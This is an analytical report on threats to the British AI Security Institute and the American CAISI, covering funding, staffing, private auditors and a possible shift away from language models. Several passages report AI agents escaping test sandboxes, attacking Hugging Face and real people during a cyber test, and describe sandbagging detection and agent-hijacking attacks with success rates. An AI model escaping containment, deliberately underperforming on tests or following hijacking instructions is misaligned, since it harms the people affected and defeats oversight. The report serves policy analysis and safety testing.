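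But alarm does not necessarily benefit the existing institute. Its £120 million was less than a third of the £415 million that techUK counted for AI security, and new bodies received much of the rest. The institute's own tests had also caused one of the summer's incidents, which a less friendly government could have used as a reason to take the work away.

The same events drew attention to the American centre and strengthened the existing case for funding it, but they did not change the amount Congress provided. The day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the attack "underscores the urgency" of the centre's mission. Michael Kratsios told him that the centre could use more resources. But Trump had requested an increase in April and the House committee had approved its bill in June, both before the attack.

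Timing may explain part of the difference. Healey had a Budget due in October and could add the money himself. In Washington, the House Appropriations Committee had adopted its spending bill covering NIST in May, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its own bills for 2027 until 12 November. Congress could therefore still respond to the incidents, so it is too early to conclude that they had no effect on American funding.

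Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects support to come in bursts. He told Transformer that nothing may happen until capabilities rise and someone gets frightened or hurt. If he is right, the centre's supporters need a bill ready before the next serious incident, because legislators may otherwise turn to whichever agency seems able to act first. The Brennan Center argues that existing American agencies are poorly prepared for that role, and reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

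### Do other agencies need the staff?

CISA's losses should make the centre's specialists more valuable to the rest of the government. Transformer says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre has worked on federal purchasing with the General Services Administration and on rogue agents with the NSA and CISA. An administration that closed it would have to find this expertise elsewhere, in competition with companies that pay better. Kratsios told the House hearing that he wants the centre to recruit specialists for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government between other jobs.

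Yet scarcity did not keep Collin Burns in his post. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall then resigned in July after about three months as director, although he had served in the first Trump administration and had no such obvious political liability.

The centre continued its technical work despite the departures, as its GLM-5.2 assessment and October guidance show. Its headcount was roughly the same in mid-2026 as in early 2025, though new recruits may have replaced people who left. The British institute had no obvious loss of staff during the summer's reorganisation.

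The staff's scarce expertise may protect them and their work without protecting the institution. According to Transformer, some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State. They see a possible conflict between checking AI for danger and the Commerce Department's main purpose, promoting economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security resources that the testers could use. A move could strengthen the testing, but a badly managed one could drive away a team of 30 people who have plenty of other offers.

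### Could private evaluators replace a government tester?

The White House accord encourages companies to use independent auditors, and developers are promoting the idea themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require developers to submit to third-party reviews. Private auditors can pay more and hire faster than either government. If they do the testing well, a finance minister might reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund it too.

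The main objection is that a developer chooses its own evaluator. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare AI with medicines and aircraft, whose makers cannot certify their own products. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would fund the audits through fees. Auditors could then report bad news without fearing that the client would hire someone more agreeable next time.

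Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But their plan is also exposed to this problem, because a White House that can pressure a government tester could also pressure the clearinghouse, and perhaps steer audits towards lenient firms. Private auditors would still make interference harder, because several firms would hold the evidence instead of one office. The Brennan Center would rather have Congress create an independent authority that tests models itself and possibly licenses them.

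Private evaluators also make mistakes. TechRadar reports that in several of the year's incidents, the agents escaped during tests by Irregular, an Israeli firm that developers hire. This shows that somebody needs to set rules for testing dangerous agents and check that evaluators follow them, but not that government testers are safer, since the British institute had similar trouble in its own tests.

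There is also no agreed way yet to do the tests. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent if only one of them checked every step. Developing common methods suits a public body, since a private firm has less reason to share methods that give it an advantage over competitors.

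On balance, private auditors make a government tester more necessary, though not for testing every model. It could repeat a sample of their work, examine risks that require classified knowledge, and judge which auditing firms are competent. It would still need staff who can break a model's safeguards themselves, because officials who have never done so would struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. British ministers seem to accept that private auditing does not replace the institute. They gave the institute £120 million in a Budget that, according to techUK, provided no dedicated money for the government's plan to develop third-party auditing. In the United States, the accord promotes auditors, but the centre remains small and has no permanent director, so it is poorly placed to check their work.

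## Would a change in AI architecture do more damage than politics?

Both institutes built most of their tests for large language models, which learn by predicting text. If the most dangerous AI of the next decade works on different principles, even a well-funded institute with government support could have the wrong tools. Politics has done more damage so far, especially in the United States, and will probably remain the greater danger there. In Britain the comparison is closer because the political shocks have been milder.

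### Why the tests might become obsolete

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known critics of language models, thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence. When Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, asked him whether today's models would lead to it, he answered "Absolutely no". In a lecture in April 2026 he called language models "completely helpless" in the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build "world models" instead. Such a system predicts how an action it might take would change the present state of the world, and it can use those predictions to plan. It would learn from video, images, audio and scientific data as well as text. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to try this.

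If he is right, the AI Security Institute's tests could miss a dangerous system. The institute states that it "primarily" evaluates language models, and many of its tests make a request in words and grade the reply. A system built around a world model might be dangerous because of what it plans and does, and might never produce a written explanation, so it could get a low score on the question sets despite the danger.

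But LeCun's prediction is about human-level intelligence, and the institutes look for dangers that arrive well before that. Language models can already break into Zero Energy, the British institute's simulated company network. LeCun also thinks today's agents might be dangerous, because they can't predict the consequences of their actions. So if he is right, the institutes would still have to test language models for years, and the new systems would add to their work before replacing any of it.

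### What would still be useful?

| Asset | Dependence on language models | What would carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | High for written questions and attacks on safeguards, low for simulated networks | Tasks that testers judge by the result; records of how long human experts took |
| Testing software | Moderate | Tools for isolating agents and running many tests at once |
| Secure facilities | Low, unless the new systems are robots or need unusual chips | Computers and protected networks |
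| Staff | Low to moderate | Knowledge of hacking, biology, chemistry and statistics |
| Developer agreements | Low if today's companies adopt the new architecture, high if newcomers do | Agreements with the existing companies |
| Links to security agencies | Very low | Nearly everything |

The test sets vary most in how well they would survive a change in architecture. For chemistry and biology, the British institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design, and compared the models' answers with those of people with doctorates. A system that doesn't converse couldn't answer them. But any system that can operate a computer can attempt a "cyber range", a simulated computer network in which testers hide short pieces of text and see how many the AI can reach.

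Even there, the institute would have to change some of its measurements. In its main series of cyber tests, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare results from year to year. To test a system that doesn't work in tokens, it would need another measure of effort and would probably have to start its trend line again.

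The methods for catching deceptive models are more vulnerable to a change in architecture. One worry is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for written reasoning about sandbagging and found none. This kind of search works only if a model writes its reasoning down. The institute also has probes that it uses to look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. Testers could probably retrain these for another kind of neural network, but the probes were already less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task.

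The AI Security Institute released Inspect as a framework for "large language model evaluation", according to its *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*. The original features included prompts, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model. The institute's wider testing platform is less specialised. An engineering guide it published in June 2026 divides testing infrastructure into five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. Most of the dependence on language models is in Evaluate, since testers would have to isolate and run any capable agent, whatever its architecture. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, so the institute wouldn't have to rewrite it alone.

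Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset", and the inventory supports them. Someone who knows how attackers move through a network can judge whether any AI system does this well. A specialist in tricking chatbots would have more to relearn, but would still know how to look for a safeguard's weak points.

The institutes' existing agreements with developers could cover systems with a new architecture if Google or OpenAI built them. A newcomer such as AMI Labs would first have to agree to testing, and the British institute took years to earn its current partners' trust.

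The British institute's links to security agencies are the safest from a change in architecture, because national security officials would want to know about a dangerous system however it worked. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's then director, describes exercises it ran that year to prepare these officials for new AI abilities. The institute's mandate is also broad enough to cover a new architecture. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission of minimising surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI", with no mention of language models.

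### From school puzzles to simulated companies

The institutes have already been through one large technical change. In 2023 the leading models were chatbots. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, emerged in late 2024, and developers increasingly turned models into agents. This change was smaller than the one LeCun expects, but it shows how fast the institutes can rebuild their tests.

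In the spring of 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It tested models' hacking skills with 83 public puzzles written for secondary-school pupils and 12 for university students. These puzzles would soon have been useless for measuring the best models. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had completed some tasks that normally require a human with ten years' experience.

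Testing agents also meant testing the software around the model. This software, called a scaffold, lets a model use tools or break a task into steps, and a good one can make the same model far more capable. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on the SWE-bench programming problems by almost 40%, so testers who examined only the bare model would have underestimated what its users could do with it. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving their own scaffold for cyber tasks, which raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to perform equally well.

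In August 2025 the AI Security Institute published tools for keeping agents inside a closed test environment, or sandbox. In March 2026 it added a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of one.

In May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest cyber tasks, which take human experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. It also became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, though it solved the harder one in only three of ten attempts. Because none of the tasks was longer than 12 hours, the institute could no longer tell where the model's limit was (AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It promised harder tests, one of which, Zero Energy, took five months to build. By 1 December the institute could use Zero Energy to distinguish older models from newer ones, but not to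 find the limit of the best.

The rebuilding extended to the testing method itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that letting an agent use more computing power changes how capable it appears, and even how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. The computing limits that had made chatbots easy to compare obscured what agents could do.

Containment was the slowest to change. In July 2026, agents acted against real people during a cyber test. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that it had allowed them open internet access because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Most of the harmful actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. An institute can therefore keep its tests fairly current while its assumptions about the systems it tests go out of date.

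### The American centre and hijacked agents

The American centre adapted with far fewer people. Its early work on agents concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website to make an agent that reads them do something harmful. Staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, a free set of test scenarios from ETH Zurich. They added attacks that made an agent run a stranger's program, send away a user's files or write personalised phishing emails, and connected the set to Inspect (CAISI's *Technical Blog*).

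The results showed how quickly an old test can mislead. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks, which the Americans and testers from the British institute designed for this model, succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate set of five harmful tasks, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

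The centre published this work on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, and continued it after the renaming. A year later staff helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so the testers couldn't infer a model's security from its general ability.

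The centre was slower to work on standards for agents than to test them. It launched its agent standards initiative in February 2026, 13 months after the hijacking results, and was then still asking the public for comments on threats and safeguards, ExecutiveGov reported.

The centre could work quickly on tests partly because it borrowed its scenarios from Switzerland, some of its software from Britain, and the competition data from the company Gray Swan. This is sensible for a staff of about 30, but after a real change in architecture there might be little to borrow, because everyone else would be rebuilding too.

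### Why agents were the easier case

Agents and reasoning models are still language models that take in and produce text, so Inspect could be used to test them once its engineers had added the right tools. The same companies made them, under the same agreements. Reasoning models also gave testers new evidence, because their written reasoning can contain clues to what they are doing. A system with a new architecture could lack both the text and the written reasoning, and also come from a developer the institutes haven't worked with.

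The record therefore shows only the minimum time the institutes would need. If building a new simulated network took five months when staff already understood the systems they were testing, building a full set of tests for unfamiliar systems would probably take a few years. Two years is a reasonable guess, though nobody has evidence for a precise number.

However, a test can also become obsolete because AI systems have become safer. Hijacking works because current agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data in a single input and cannot reliably tell them apart. An architecture that separated the two could remove the weakness that hijacking tests measure.

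### Frequency and warning

Political shocks have been common since November 2023, while no rival architecture has displaced language models at the frontier. The American institute went through months of doubt in early 2025, and in 2026 its director was removed and its assessments were reportedly halted. The British institute lost early access to at least one important model.

A 24% yearly chance of replacement also looks high against the longer record. Today's language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. If the chance of a replacement had been 24% a year, the transformer would have had only about an 8% chance of lasting the nine years since then. At 5% a year, it would have had a 63% chance. The past may be a poor guide, though, because AI companies now use their models to help make the next ones, and those models might find a better design sooner than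 people would.

The institutes should also get more warning of a new architecture than of a political decision. LeCun said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Research papers, investments and weak early versions would probably come first. The White House removed Collin Burns four days into his job, and Burnham broke up the British institute's department within days of taking office. But an institute can use a warning only if it has staff free to act on it, and both institutes were struggling to keep up with language models in 2026.

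### Damage and recovery

A new architecture would ruin some test sets and part of the software, and might make some agreements irrelevant, but it would leave the staff, the security links and the budget in place. A government hostile to the institute can take away any of these assets and can also close the institute, which no technical change could do by itself.

The greatest difference is that the institute can repair the damage from a technical change itself, and can start at once as long as it has money and access to the new systems. After a political shock, it usually has to wait for the people who caused the damage to change their minds or leave office. Sometimes they do so quickly. The British institute was testing new American models again within weeks, but the American centre still had no permanent director in late November.

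### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these differences combine. Take one capacity-year to be everything an institute can normally do in a year. The expected loss per year from either danger is then

*expected yearly loss = yearly probability × share of capacity lost × years to rebuild.*

The figures here are assumptions, because no one has measured how likely either kind of shock is or how much capacity it would remove. If a political shock has a 30% chance of happening each year and cuts the institute's capacity by 40% for two years, the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.40 × 2 = 0.24 capacity-years per year. If a change of architecture would cut capacity by 50% for two years, each change would remove one capacity-year. The expected loss would match that from politics only if such a change had a 24% chance of happening each year, or roughly once every four years.

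An architectural change once every 20 years, or a 5% chance each year, seems easier to defend. At that rate, the expected damage from politics is almost five times as large. It is also fairly pessimistic to assume that such a change would cost the institute half its capacity, since the staff and the security links would largely survive.

The ranking reverses under other assumptions that are not absurd.

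| Assumptions | Political loss | Architectural loss | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political shock 30% a year, costing 40% for two years; new architecture 5% a year, costing 50% for two years | 0.24 | 0.05 | Politics |
| The same, but a new architecture is 10% likely and costs 80% for three years | 0.24 | 0.24 | Equal |
| The same as the first row, but a new architecture is 30% likely | 0.24 | 0.30 | Architecture |
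| The same as the first row, but a political shock costs 20% for six months | 0.03 | 0.05 | Architecture |

The last row is closest to the British experience, where shocks did limited damage. When all of a country's parties support its institute, new technology is a relatively larger threat because the political risk is smaller. The first row fits the American centre better, though its 30% figure may be too low, given two damaging episodes in three years.

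The formula assumes that an institute stays at its reduced level and then recovers all at once. If it recovered steadily, both losses would be half as large and the ranking would stay the same. The formula's more serious weakness is that it counts every lost year equally. A year in which testers cannot examine an unfamiliar and dangerous system may matter much more than a year of reduced work on familiar ones. With the numbers in the first row, it would have to matter about five times as much for an architecture change to be as great a danger as politics. That is possible, and it is the best reason to prepare for an architecture change even though one is unlikely.

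### How political damage makes adaptation harder

The calculation also treats the dangers as separate, but a political shock makes the next technical one worse. Suppose that rebuilding the tests takes two years for an institute at full capacity. An institute that has lost 40% of its capacity to politics would do the same work with the remaining 60%, so it would need about three years and four months. The damage from the new architecture would rise by two-thirds, from 1 capacity-year to about 1.7. This combination wouldn't be rare, because a 30% annual chance of a political shock means a 51% chance of at least one in any two-year period.

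Losing staff would do the most harm, because experienced people carry over to a new architecture better than the institutes' other assets and would have to rebuild the rest. Losing access would be almost as harmful, because testers can't design a test for a system they have never examined, and open-weight versions of a new architecture might not exist for some time. During the September 2026 access dispute, the British institute at least had years of experience with OpenAI's and Anthropic's older models. With an unfamiliar architecture, the same delay would leave it with almost nothing to work on.

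A narrow mandate can do damage more slowly. An official could read "demonstrable risks" in the American centre's mandate strictly and forbid work on a new kind of system until it had hurt someone, but staff would need to start that work well before then.

### Would a government close the institute or expand it?

A new architecture would also let a government that already disliked its institute argue that the staff were experts in outdated technology and that private firms or a security agency should take over. This would sound reasonable to people who didn't know how many of the institute's assets would carry over. The American centre is more vulnerable to this argument because it is smaller and other agencies already want parts of its work.

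The rise of agents suggests that a change in AI architecture could strengthen the institutes, at least while the danger is visible. British ministers gave their institute more money after the incidents of 2026. In the United States, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, cited the centre's view that security worries about agents "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies. Its list of problems to solve includes agents that misbehave because developers cannot guarantee their reliability, which is close to what others call loss of control.

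A new architecture might not attract such support at first. If it appeared in factory robots or scientific software, few politicians would see it as a matter for an institute known for testing chatbots, and the staff would have to persuade them before there was an incident to cite. The British institute's directors could make that case to a prime minister who reads their letters, but the American centre had no permanent director to make it.
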